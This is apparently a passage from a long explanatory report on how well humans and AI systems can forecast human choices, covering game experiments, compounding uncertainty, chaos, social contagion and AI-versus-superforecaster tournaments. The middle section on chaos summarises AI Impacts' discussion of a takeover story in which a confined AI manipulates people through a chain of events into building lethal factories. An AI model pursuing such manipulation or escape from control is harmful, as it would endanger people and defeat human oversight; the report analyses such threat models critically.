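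To find out what the network had learned that the theories had missed, the team changed the level-2 model so that a player's error rate could vary from game to game. This raised the model's completeness to 96%. People reasoned worse in complicated games, and their ability to work out their own best reply varied more than their ability to judge the opponent.

Games were easier when one equilibrium gave both players their highest possible payoff. They were harder when finding the equilibrium took more steps of reasoning, or when each option was much better against one reply and much worse against the other. In harder games, choices followed payoffs less closely. The team combined these features into an index of complexity and tested it on 1,008 new people playing 500 new games. People took longer and were less sure of their answers in games that scored higher on the index, though the correlations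 were weak (0.23 and 0.24).

If people's choices get closer to a coin toss as a situation gets harder to think through, even a perfect forecast becomes less informative for a political planner. A cabinet crisis is much harder to think through than a table with four cells. However, ministers have advisers and days to consider, while the participants had ten minutes for 20 games and little to lose.

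The experiment covers only first moves, so nobody learned from a result, built a reputation, took revenge or returned a favour, all of which are common in real politics. Zhu and colleagues add that outcomes and the opponent's intentions are often ambiguous outside the laboratory.

They also excluded every game whose only equilibrium requires players to randomise, such as rock-paper-scissors, where a predictable player can be beaten. Those games are the closest in structure to a contest between a planner and someone trying not to be predicted.

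### Do general language models know how people play?

The network learned from tens of thousands of decisions in games very similar to the ones it had to predict. A planner facing an unfamiliar crisis has no such records and would have to rely on what a general LLM has learned about people from text.

Early results were poor. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (2025, first released in 2024), Liu, Geng and colleagues asked models to predict people's choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or an even chance of $10. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the gamble that paid more on average, compared with only 0.48 for people's real choices. Its predictions for monkeys were closer to what humans did than its predictions for humans. In earlier research, human participants also assumed too much rationality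 when they interpreted other people's choices, so the models may have learned this mistake from human writing.

Gambles have no opponent, and those models are now old. The guessing game is a better test here, because playing it well against people requires predicting what they will do. In *Strategizing with AI* (2025), Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues gave it to five models, including ChatGPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The models played closer to the equilibrium than the people in the original experiments. Techworld BD's *AI models overestimate human rationality in strategic games* (2025) describes this as a tendency to overestimate how strategically most people reason. But *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* found that the agents it tested reasoned at levels 0 to 1, below the human results in earlier experiments.

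Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, offers a general explanation for why LLMs and people play differently. On this account, a human decision is the answer from classical theory plus a correction that arises because people have limited time and attention:

$$y_{\text{human}} = y_{\text{strategic}} + \delta, \qquad y_{\text{LLM}} = y_{\text{strategic}}$$

An LLM's training data includes the textbook solutions to famous games, so it can retrieve them without doing the calculation and avoids the limits that produce $\delta$. Teo, an independent researcher, proposes four tests of this idea but reports no experiment. The supporting evidence is a table of fifteen earlier studies, in which LLMs were mostly fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people.

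Teo's account fits the guessing game much better than it fits the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. One study in the table found that GPT-3.5 was more cooperative than humans in a single round, cooperating 65% of the time compared with their 37%. The textbook solution is never to cooperate, so a model that merely retrieved it would have cooperated less often than humans.

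It is also about how LLMs play, not how well they predict people. The psychology and economics literature describes $\delta$ at length, and a model could retrieve those descriptions too.

Barak and Costa-Gomes, also cited in the table, found that people choose significantly lower numbers in the guessing game when they think their opponents are LLMs. A forecast based on how people treat each other may therefore be wrong about how they will treat a machine.

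*The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, 2026) more systematically compares the choices of four open models with those of people who had played the same games. These were all 144 possible two-by-two games in which each player ranks the outcomes from 1 to 4 without ties.

Three of the models, two versions of Qwen2.5 and one of Llama 3.1, played somewhat like people. They chose the theoretically recommended option less often as games became more complex, with correlations of −0.40 to −0.42, compared with −0.44 for people. In the best-fitting level-k model, they were near level 1, as people were, but their choices depended about twice as strongly on payoffs as people's did. The fourth model, GPT-OSS, which works through a problem in text before it answers, had a fitted level of 2.07 and was much less affected by complexity (−0.18).

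Eighteen of the games have two equilibria, like the one between the minister and her colleagues. Pairs of people reached one of them 47–53% of the time, about as often as if they had tossed coins. GPT-OSS reached one 44–56% of the time, and the other models only 17–33%. A forecaster is unlikely to predict where such a pair will end up when the players themselves anticipate each other no better than chance.

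Ferraz and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read information from the models' internal activity. The classifiers could identify which option the model's own payoffs favoured, but did no better than chance at identifying which option the opponent's payoffs favoured. This fits a level-1 player, who treats the opponent as random and so doesn't need to look at the opponent's payoffs. The information may still have been there in a form the classifiers could not detect.

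Some newer models probably still assume that people are too rational, but the evidence is indirect. In a working paper, Bini, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave models a wide range of tests that psychologists and economists had designed to reveal human biases. More advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, such as how much risk to accept, but the advanced large models often gave the rational answer to questions about beliefs. Together with the results for GPT-OSS and the guessing game, this suggests that models with more training in reasoning tend to play above the typical human level. Most of these studies, however, recorded only what the models did themselves. Liu and colleagues asked models what a person would do, which is more useful, but they tested models from 2024. Asking a current model to predict the human choices in Zhu and colleagues' games would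 be a much more direct test.

### Learning about an opponent from past moves

An LLM may not need to know how people usually play if it can watch one opponent for long enough. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, tested this with repeated rock-paper-scissors. Earlier researchers had recorded 411 people playing 300 rounds each against simple bots. Some bots followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing whatever would beat the player's previous move. Others tracked patterns in the player's moves to counter them. Wang's team, most of them at Google DeepMind, had four LLMs play the same games under matched conditions.

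Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash and OpenAI's GPT 5.1 beat the fixed-rule bots more often than people did. They detected the bots' patterns sooner, but people ended with similar win rates. Neither people nor models beat the most complex bot. GPT-OSS did worse than people, and got worse as the record of past rounds grew.

To find out why, the team used AlphaEvolve, in which an LLM repeatedly rewrites short programs to improve their score. Programs scored well if they were simple and predicted a player's next move accurately. The best simple program for humans counted how often the opponent had played each move. The one for Gemini counted how often each move followed each of the other moves, and the one for GPT 5.1 kept an even more detailed record. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these programs are only hypotheses about what goes on inside a player, but the differences between them would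 explain why Gemini and GPT 5.1 won more.

The programs for people also predicted the LLMs' moves badly, and the programs for LLMs predicted people badly. So asking an LLM what it would do is a poor way to forecast a person, but an LLM may still find patterns in a record of someone's moves faster than a human would.

It is unclear how much this helps against real people. The bots were designed to follow patterns and never detected that an opponent was predicting them. A person who keeps losing is likely to try something else. The programs for every player in the study, human or LLM, also assumed an opponent who wasn't modelling that player in return.

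A system also has to use what it has worked out. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested whether open models do this in three kinds of game with hidden information: repeated two-by-two games against an opponent with an unknown strategy, a simplified form of poker, and The Chameleon, in which players try to identify the one who doesn't know a secret word. The opponents were computer strategies or other LLMs.

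The team trained simple classifiers and regressions to predict hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, from a model's internal activity, and also asked the model directly. The predictions from internal activity were more accurate than the model's answers in four of five comparisons. For most of the hidden facts tested, a similar predictor trained on the game's text did little better than chance, so some of the inference had apparently taken place inside the models.

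The models would have improved their payoffs in about 95% of games if they had chosen the best action given their internal estimates. Writing those estimates into the prompt didn't reliably help. A model that plays badly may therefore still have a good forecast, and asking for the forecast may not bring it out. These models were fairly small, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and stronger ones may be better at acting on their estimates.

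The estimates also became less reliable as a game went on. The models gave too much weight to the first and latest moves, and their belief updates drifted further from the rules of probability with each round. Sobotka and colleagues warn that short tests can miss such failures, which appear only late in a long interaction.

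## How uncertainty grows along a chain of events

Repealing a law might require a resignation, a successor who supports repeal, and a vote in parliament. A forecaster who is usually right about each step can still be wrong about the whole sequence.

### Multiplying the steps

The probability that every event in a chain happens is

$$P(E_1, \ldots, E_n) = P(E_1) \times P(E_2 \mid E_1) \times \cdots \times P(E_n \mid E_1, \ldots, E_{n-1})$$

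where the vertical bar means "given that". If each of ten steps has a 90% chance given the ones before it, all ten happen with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35. With twenty steps, the probability is 0.12. A plan can therefore look safe at every stage and still be likely to fail.

| Chance of each step | All 10 happen | All 20 happen | Steps before the chance drops below half |
|---|---|---|---|
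| 80% | 0.11 | 0.01 | 4 |
| 90% | 0.35 | 0.12 | 7 |
| 95% | 0.60 | 0.36 | 14 |
| 99% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 69 |

Halving the risk of failure at each step roughly doubles the number of steps a plan can have for the same chance of success. Better forecasting lets a planner compare many possible plans and find one with fewer or safer steps, but it doesn't by itself reduce the risk at each step.

### Many routes to one result

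Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the probability of one exact sequence, but a planner who wants the law repealed may not care which sequence leads to repeal. Ten steps that can each go two ways produce 1,024 sequences. The probability of repeal is the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences that end in it.

With only one branching point, the calculation is

$$P(\text{repeal}) = P(\text{resigns})\,P(\text{repeal} \mid \text{resigns}) + P(\text{stays})\,P(\text{repeal} \mid \text{stays})$$

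Suppose a minister has a 55% chance of resigning, and a law has a 40% chance of being repealed if she resigns and a 35% chance if she stays. The overall chance of repeal is about 38%. Knowing her decision in advance would only change that estimate to 40% or 35%, so uncertainty about it hardly matters. If the chances of repeal were instead 80% and 5%, knowing her decision would make the forecast much more accurate.

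Different chains of events can also lead to the same outcome. Suppose a country has two parties, and whichever is in power has a 90% chance of winning the next election. The party now in power has about a 35% chance of winning the next ten elections in a row, but about a 55% chance of winning the tenth, because it can lose power and regain it.

In this country each party wins half of all elections in the long run, so the base rate is 0.5. Knowing who governs today lowers the expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.09 for the next election, but only to 0.247 for the tenth. The forecast for the tenth election is still calibrated but barely better than a coin toss.

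### Errors with a common cause

Suppose each of a plan's ten steps has a 99% chance of happening if the governing party's discipline is strong and an 81% chance if it is weak, and that strong and weak discipline are equally likely. Each step then has a 90% chance overall, but the chance that all ten happen is about 51%, compared with 35% if the steps were independent.

The formula still works here, but the probability should be higher than 0.9 after the first step, because each success is evidence of strong discipline and so makes success at the next step more likely. Estimating each step separately and multiplying the results can make a reasonable plan look hopeless.

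When errors add up, a common cause makes the forecast worse. Suppose a forecaster estimates how long each of a bill's ten stages will take, and is typically wrong by a week per stage. If the errors are unrelated, many of them cancel, and the total is typically wrong by about three weeks. If one hostile committee chair delays every stage, nothing cancels and the total is wrong by ten. In general, for $n$ errors of typical size $\sigma$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between each pair,

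$$\text{typical total error} = \sigma\sqrt{n + n(n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the bill's total error is 7.4 weeks.

This matters for AI forecasters because a single model usually makes every forecast in the chain. An LLM that assumes people are more rational than they are, as some have done in experiments, may make the same mistake about the minister, her successor and parliament.

### Errors that grow exponentially

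In a chaotic system, errors multiply instead of adding up. A small initial error $\varepsilon_0$ grows to about $\varepsilon_0 e^{\lambda t}$ after time $t$, where $\lambda$ (lambda) is the growth rate, which physicists call the Lyapunov exponent. If a forecaster can tolerate an error of size $\Delta$, the forecast stays useful for roughly

$$T \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon_0}$$

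Because of the logarithm, each tenfold improvement in measurement extends the forecast by the same amount of time. Heninger and Johnson use the weather as an example. Simulations of the atmosphere are fairly accurate for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than guessing from a place's historical climate.

Jeffrey Heninger worked through a simpler case, a game of pinball, for the research group AI Impacts. Three round disks stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board. Each disk has a radius $R$ of 2 cm, and the gap $L$ between any two is 5 cm. The player tries to keep a ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

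Imagine two balls on parallel paths a tiny distance $d$ apart. Growth in the gap between them works like this:

1. The balls hit a disk at slightly different points. Because the disk is curved, its surface faces slightly different directions at those points, and the directions differ by an angle of at least $d/R$.
2. A bounce doubles the difference, so the balls leave at an angle of at least $2d/R$ to each other.
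3. By the time they have travelled the distance $L$ to the next disk, they are at least $2Ld/R$ apart.

With these measurements, $2L/R$ is 5, so the gap grows at least fivefold with every bounce. An initial error the size of an atom, $10^{-10}$ metres, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit the middle of a disk while the other missed it.

A launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre would allow predictions for about three bounces. Making it a thousand times more accurate would add only about four more, and a millionfold improvement, down to the size of an atom, would bring the total to about 12. Even a more intelligent predictor couldn't get past this limit, because under quantum mechanics, fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its speed less certain.

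### From pinballs to people

Heninger argues against a kind of story about AI described in AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023). In the story, a system confined to a computer says something that makes its listener use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet. This starts a sequence of events too complicated for any human to follow, which ends with tiny factories being built that can kill everyone. The page calls this ridiculous because some event in the chain will depend on something chaotic.

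That is a good objection to plans that work only if a long series of tiny effects happens exactly as intended. But according to the page, few people's worries about AI depend on such a plan. The more important question is whether ordinary human decisions are chaotic too.

AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews evidence from molecules to societies and finds both chaotic and non-chaotic behaviour at nearly every scale. One of the clearest examples is the retina's response to a flashing light. Below nine flashes a second, the retina's cells respond to every flash in the same way. Above nine, the response repeats only every second flash, and above twelve, every fourth. Above fifteen, it becomes chaotic, and people say the light flickers.

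The evidence is less clear for the whole brain. Electrical recordings show chaos during epileptic seizures, but researchers disagree about whether normal recordings show chaos or just noise. In chaotic systems of neurons, errors typically grow severalfold in less than a second. Heninger therefore thinks that even the most accurate copy of a brain that is physically possible would stop matching the original's chaotic activity within about a second.

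But a decision can be predictable even when the brain activity behind it is not, because many different patterns of activity can lead to the same vote. If the minister has sided with her party in 200 votes out of 200, she will probably do so again tomorrow, whatever her individual neurons do. *Chaos in Humans* itself calls it "clearly false" that all human behaviour is unpredictable over long periods.

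The horizon formula is also hard to apply to politics because it needs a growth rate, and nobody has measured one for a cabinet crisis. There may not even be a single rate. One member's change of mind can bring down a government with a majority of one, but makes no difference to a government with a majority of 40. A chain of political events can pass through both kinds of situation, so small errors may vanish at one step and grow enormously at the next.

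### Does the argument prove too much?

Critics of the chaos argument reply that humans live in the same chaotic world, yet they win wars, run companies and send people to the Moon. If chaos made long-term planning impossible for a superintelligence, these critics argue, such planning should be impossible for humans too.

Heninger anticipates this objection. Some people are much better than others at real pinball, even though nobody can predict a ball that bounces many times. Professional players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps that score points and send it back to them. They avoid the parts of the board where the ball's motion is chaotic.

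He gives three reasons why people can often predict each other despite the chaos in their brains. First, the relevant part of the brain may not be behaving chaotically at the time. Second, the chaos may have stable statistics, so the probability of each action is predictable even if the action isn't. Third, people can imagine themselves in someone else's place using a brain that works in much the same way. A machine built very differently might lack this last advantage, though it could partly make up for it by learning from records of human behaviour.

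These answers defend the argument by narrowing it. Some events are unpredictable for any intelligence, but we can't infer from this how much better than humans a superintelligence could be at predicting everything else. To show that its advantage would be small, one would have to argue that humans have already found most of the useful patterns in the world, which chaos theory alone doesn't establish.

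AI Impacts makes a similar criticism of Barak and Edelman, who argue that human leaders with AI advisers could compete with a superintelligent AI over long time horizons. As evidence, they cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They infer that intelligence matters less in jobs with longer time horizons.

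AI Impacts accepts that extra intelligence may help less in chaotic situations, but thinks the data could also reflect a trade-off between intelligence and other qualities leaders need, such as charisma. It considers Barak and Edelman's conclusion unlikely, because humans are bad at many things that don't seem inherently unpredictable.

Like a professional pinball player, a planner can also avoid plans that depend on chaotic events, or correct its course as it goes.

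### What stays predictable

Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day five years from now, but July that year will almost certainly be warmer than January. Some features of human affairs also stay predictable long after the details become uncertain.

On 9 August 1945, cloud and smoke hid the Japanese city of Kokura from the American bomber crew sent to attack it, so they dropped their atomic bomb on Nagasaki instead. Aeon's *Without chaos theory social science will never understand the world* uses chance events in the war, including the effect of clouds, to argue that the usual search for regular patterns in society is futile. But some outcomes may depend much less on the weather. A month earlier, nobody could have predicted which city the bomb would destroy, but Japan's defeat was already very likely.

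Institutions make some events predictable by limiting how much any individual matters. If a constitution requires an election every four years, a forecaster can be fairly confident when the next one will be without knowing who will stand. A government with a large majority will probably pass its budget even if the finance minister resigns. A planner that can achieve its goals through these processes needs much less foresight than one whose plan depends on a particular conversation.

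Averages across a large group are often predictable too, but only if people decide more or less independently. When they copy each other, one person's surprising choice makes others more likely to choose the same thing, and a small accident can change the result for the whole group.

### The Music Lab experiment

History happens only once, so it is usually impossible to tell how much of a result was luck. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes an experiment that let the same situation play out several times. Its website, Music Lab, let 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, listen to, rate and download 48 unfamiliar songs.

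Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. Others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group among eight "worlds". Every song started with zero downloads in each world, and participants saw only the counts from their own. Because the worlds began with the same songs and similar groups of people, any large differences between them had to come from chance and from people influencing each other.

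A song's share of the downloads varied more between these worlds than between groups that chose without seeing the download counts. In the first experiment, songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, the website listed them with the most popular at the top, which made the counts more influential, and the differences between worlds grew.

Quality still affected how well a song did. The researchers measured quality by the song's popularity among people who couldn't see the counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

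Salganik and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that social influence limits prediction "irrespective of how much skill or information one has". Knowing more about the songs, or about the participants as a group, would not have removed the differences between worlds. But a forecaster who also knew who would arrive first in each world, and what those people liked, could have made better predictions, although in practice nobody has that information before the process starts.

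A standard example from probability theory shows how early accidents can decide a result. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. A ball is drawn at random and put back with another of the same colour, and this is repeated many times. The proportion of red balls eventually settles near a fixed value, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

In the urn, unlike in pinball, the forecast gets better as the process goes on, because later draws have less and less effect on the proportion of each colour. At the start, nobody can predict the final proportion. But if the colours are level after 100 draws, the final proportion of red will be between about 40% and 60% with 95% probability. If a political campaign works like this, a planner may be able to tell fairly early whether it has caught on, even if they couldn't predict this at the start.

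The Music Lab experiment doesn't show how strong this effect is in politics, or even in the real music business. The researchers expect social influence to be much stronger in real markets, which have advertising and critics. Participants in the experiment could take part only once and could not discuss the songs.

### How far a post spreads

In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Travis Martin and colleagues tested prediction on Twitter, a real network where people copy each other. They used 852 million posts with links, all from February 2015, and tried to predict how many times other users would share each one. They trained their models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last week.

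The team chose to use only information from before a post appeared. Many studies that claim high accuracy predict a post's final total from its early performance. That is much easier, as the urn suggests, but less useful to someone deciding what to post.

Martin and colleagues measured accuracy with $R^2$, as in the Fragile Families Challenge. Predictions based on a post's content, including its topic and how often people had shared the same link before, scored less than 0.05. Predictions based on basic facts about the user scored nearly 0.2. Adding the average number of shares for that user's earlier posts raised the score to 0.42, or 0.48 for the posts with the most complete data. No other information added much.

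An earlier model that the paper discusses could predict which kinds of post would do well, but not which particular posts would. Its $R^2$ was 0.98 between the average predicted and actual numbers of shares, but only 0.34 for individual posts.

To find out how much of the remaining error was unavoidable, the team ran 8 billion simulations of posts spreading through an artificial network of 7 million accounts. This let them start the same post from the same account a thousand times and see how much the results varied. When every post was equally contagious and the forecaster knew everything about the starting conditions, the highest possible $R^2$ was about 0.93 at realistic settings.

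That ceiling fell quickly in more realistic conditions. When contagiousness varied between posts by about 15% of the average, the ceiling dropped to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew the exact value for every post. The team thinks this is because the more contagious posts spread further and their results vary more. In one set of simulations, increasing the forecaster's typical error about contagiousness from 20% to 30% lowered the ceiling from 0.8 to below 0.6.

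The simulation leaves out much of how information spreads, and $R^2$ depends heavily on a few enormous successes. The weak results for content may also be out of date, because the models used a post's topic and website but could not read the post as a modern LLM can. But better reading would not remove the randomness in the simulation, because the forecasts there already accounted for how contagious each post was.

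### Predicting one step and simulating many

Next-step prediction always starts from the person's real choices. To look several steps ahead, a model has to use its own predictions as input. In this free-running simulation, the model predicts a choice, adds it to the record as if it had happened, and uses the updated record to predict the next one.

A simple model can do well at next-step prediction and badly at simulation. Suppose someone chooses option A for 55 rounds, notices that it has stopped giving rewards, and chooses B for the next 45. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is right in 98 of the 99 rounds after the first, missing only the switch. But if it starts with A and then builds on its own predictions instead of the person's actual choices, it never switches, so it gets the last 45 rounds wrong.

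Namazova and colleagues use a similar example in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* to explain their tests of Centaur, a model trained on millions of choices from psychology experiments. In one test, option A paid out 80% of the time and option B 20% for 50 rounds, then the rates swapped. Centaur predicted the next choice better than Llama, the model it came from. In free-running simulations, however, Centaur adapted to the swap only weakly, if at all, and Llama's choices followed the expected pattern more closely.

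The comparison data in that test came from a simple computer model of learning, so the result doesn't directly show that Centaur differs from people. Another test used data from people who chose repeatedly between two options, with one free choice in some games and six in others. With six choices left, people are more willing to try an option that looks worse, because they can use what they learn. Centaur predicted people's next choices about as well as a specialised model did, but its simulated choices did not show this effect.

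Binz and colleagues had reported a more favourable result on the same task. In their free-running simulations, Centaur earned an average of 54.12 points, close to the 52.78 that people earned, and explored about as much as people did. Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each team measured. Binz and colleagues compared overall scores and an estimate of how much each participant explored, while Namazova and colleagues looked at how choices changed over a game, which a model can get wrong even if its averages match people's. But this difference in measures doesn't fully explain the disagreement about exploration.

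A simulation can drift away from what a person really does for two reasons. One is that human choices are partly unpredictable. Even a perfect model of the minister would sometimes simulate a resignation when she stayed, just as the worlds in Music Lab turned out differently from each other. A fair test therefore compares many simulated runs with many people, rather than one run with one person.

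The other reason is that the model makes mistakes and then bases later predictions on them. *CTE-Bench* (2026) shows this with LLMs that simulate software, where human randomness plays no part. In a typical test, the first wrong response came at step two or three. Even the best model completed the first ten steps without a wrong response in at most 9.8% of tests.

*Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) tested whether models could infer a player's strategy and then imitate it. GPT-5 and DeepSeek Reasoner predicted the next move well when they had the player's real history, but made more mistakes when they had to continue from their own moves. This suggests that they had partly worked out the strategy but could not follow it consistently.

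Similar problems appear with real customers. *Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model of how app users respond to rewards for watching advertisements. The model's accuracy fell substantially after one or two steps of using its own predictions as input, so the developers designed their system to look only one step ahead.

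### When other people are acting too

When a chain involves several people, the planner also doesn't know what the others will do at each step. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters, using records of Diplomacy games played without negotiation. In this board game, seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time.

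The researchers trained a small LLM, Qwen3-8B, on records of past games. Given every player's orders, it predicted the entire next board correctly 65.1% of the time. With only one player's orders, its accuracy fell to 20.8% overall and to 1.8% in the phases when armies move and fight, which is about as accurate as assuming that nobody else would do anything.

Predicting the whole board is a strict test, because one misplaced army counts as failure and a planner rarely needs to know where every army is. But a score that gives credit for each correct unit leads to a similar conclusion. With one player's orders, the model scored 84.3, while predicting that nothing would change scored 81.5.

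Larger models and longer histories helped little. GPT-6-Sol, a much stronger general model with no special training on the game records, predicted the whole board correctly 40.5% of the time when given everyone's orders, but 7.5% of the time when given only one player's. Errors also built up when models predicted several steps ahead, and the models overestimated how often plans would succeed.

Ni and colleagues found one more encouraging result using trading records from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. They asked models how likely a price was to stay the same over different lengths of time. General models overestimated this likelihood, and more so over longer periods. But a small model trained on past trades gave probabilities that matched how often prices stayed the same over all three lengths of time tested. It had learned how quickly uncertainty about the market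 grows, which a planner can use to decide how far ahead to plan.

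## AI forecasts of real events compared with the best human forecasters

In forecasting tournaments, people and AI systems predict real events, from elections to oil prices, and are scored once the outcomes are known. These events depend on many people's decisions, often several in a row, so they are closer to what a political planner faces than any laboratory game. The human standard is the superforecaster, someone whose past forecasts of world events rank among the most accurate. By the end of 2026, the best AI systems were roughly level with superforecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. Nobody had shown that AI systems were clearly better, and there was almost no evidence about how well they forecast several years ahead.

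### How an AI forecasting system works

Most AI forecasters are general LLMs, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, run by a program that takes them through a research routine. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) outlines the routine used by Cassi, a British start-up whose system was then the strongest on the institute's test. For example, suppose the question is whether a minister will leave office within three months (all the numbers here are invented).

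1. The system splits the question into smaller ones. Has the prime minister defended her? Is a reshuffle due? Does a sideways move to another ministry count as leaving?
2. It writes search queries, collects news and documents, and throws out whatever is old or irrelevant.
3. It looks for a base rate. If 30 of 200 ministers in similar trouble left within three months, the starting point is 15%.
4. Several models read the evidence separately and adjust that figure. They answer 8%, 12%, 14%, 20% and 26%.
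5. The system combines the answers. It might take the median, 14%, or, as Cassi's does, have another LLM examine the models' reasoning and produce the final forecast.

Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs tournaments for both people and bots, uses a simpler routine for its own bots. A search service summarizes the news. The model must then write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, one way the answer could be no, and one way it could be yes. Its instructions include a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo.

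Averaging several forecasts gives a better Brier score than the individual forecasts get on average (lower scores are better). Suppose two models give an event probabilities of 60% and 80%. If it happens, their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.04, an average of 0.10, while a single forecast of 70% scores 0.09. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.36 and 0.64, an average of 0.50, while the 70% forecast scores 0.49. The gain, 0.01 in both cases, equals the variance of the individual forecasts, so it disappears when the models all give the same forecast. The highest-placed open-source bot in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament includes xAI's Grok partly because Grok's errors have little in common with those of the other models.

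In a July 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander tried out a forecasting system from the start-up FutureSearch. He asked whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040, the kind of reduction a new philanthropic project hopes to achieve. The system used 212 sources, took five minutes, cost $8 and gave a probability of 7%. Its reasons included the more than 200 viruses that cause colds, the years of trials a treatment would need, and people's reluctance to keep using a nasal spray against a mild illness. A system from another start-up, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The agreement suggests that the systems weighed the evidence much as a skilled person would, but it doesn't show that any of the forecasts was right, which nobody will know until 2040.

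Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, wrote in 2025 that LLMs couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. In August 2026, he wrote on his blog, Telling the Future, that he had changed his mind. He now thinks that what people call judgement is often a shortcut for analysis they don't have time to do, and that a machine can do that analysis. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from PDFs published by Ethiopia's election board, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. He also says the systems can't open some web pages, sometimes misapply probability or rely too much on their own reasoning, and miss connections that other forecasters would make.

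On this account, much of the AI systems' strength comes from finding and processing public information that people could have used but didn't. That is real forecasting skill, but it would help a planner less in predicting what a minister will do if she has kept her intentions private.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute's test, ForecastBench, has two kinds of question. It generates dataset questions automatically from regularly updated data, such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. It takes market questions from websites where people bet on or forecast events, including Polymarket and Metaculus. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill, because they often require judgement about one-off events, whereas dataset questions reward looking up numbers and working out base rates.

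AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. By July, 17 entries ranked above them on a preliminary table that covers only those questions. Also in July, Cassi's system and an anonymous entry ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no AI had done before.

Over both kinds of question, a one-sided statistical test of Cassi's system against the superforecasters gave *p* = 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in the same direction, 41% of the time. The *p*-values for two entries from xAI were 0.16 and 0.15, and for one from Google DeepMind, 0.14. All are well above the usual threshold of 0.05, so none of these systems differed significantly from the superforecasters. This doesn't show that they are equally accurate, because a noisy comparison can also produce high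 *p*-values when there is a modest difference.

The institute cautioned that the results were more consistent with AI matching the human forecasters than beating them, that the results could change as more questions resolve, and that the human forecasts dated from 2024. The AI systems and the humans had mostly answered different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time. The institute promised a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026, but no results from it had appeared by early December.

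### People and bots on the same questions

Metaculus's tournaments avoid the adjustment by giving AIs and humans the same questions at the same time. The best known is the Metaculus Cup, which has hundreds of entrants. On 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times. Questions included whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres, and how much Brent crude oil would cost. Entrants earned the most points by being close to the right answer for as long as possible.

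Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot alone and estimated that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It beat four start-ups that had together raised more than $15 million. This suggests that the bots' success is probably due more to the general models they are built on than to elaborate research routines and private data.

In July, Metaculus's own forecasters had put the chance of a bot winning that Cup at 15%, which one result can't prove wrong.

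A Cup is still a poor test of who is more accurate. With so many entrants, the winner is usually good and lucky, and rankings change a lot from season to season. Only two of the ten best humans in the spring Cup were still in the top ten partway through the summer one, and one of Preseen's bots had fallen from the top ten to 40th. The human entrants also aren't necessarily the best in the world. According to Metaculus, the autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027, so it can't yet confirm or reverse the result.

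Metaculus runs a more careful comparison alongside the Cup. Ten professional forecasters, called Pros, answer some of the same questions as the bots, which can't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus selects the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, so that luck on the shared ones can't get a bot onto the team. It then compares the two teams' combined forecasts. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

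| Season | Bot team's average score | Clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The spring comparison used 99 questions, and its 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37. This is consistent with a modest advantage for either side, but not with a gap close to that of a year earlier. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots nearly matched them overall because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

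*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the latest round the Pros led by 0.26 points, a tiny margin compared with the variation between questions (*p* = 0.935). Four of the ten Pros beat every bot, down from nine of the ten in spring. A combined forecast from all 274 bots scored −12.08, so only a small group of specialised systems has caught up with the best humans. The change from spring to summer was too small to show whether the bots are still gaining.

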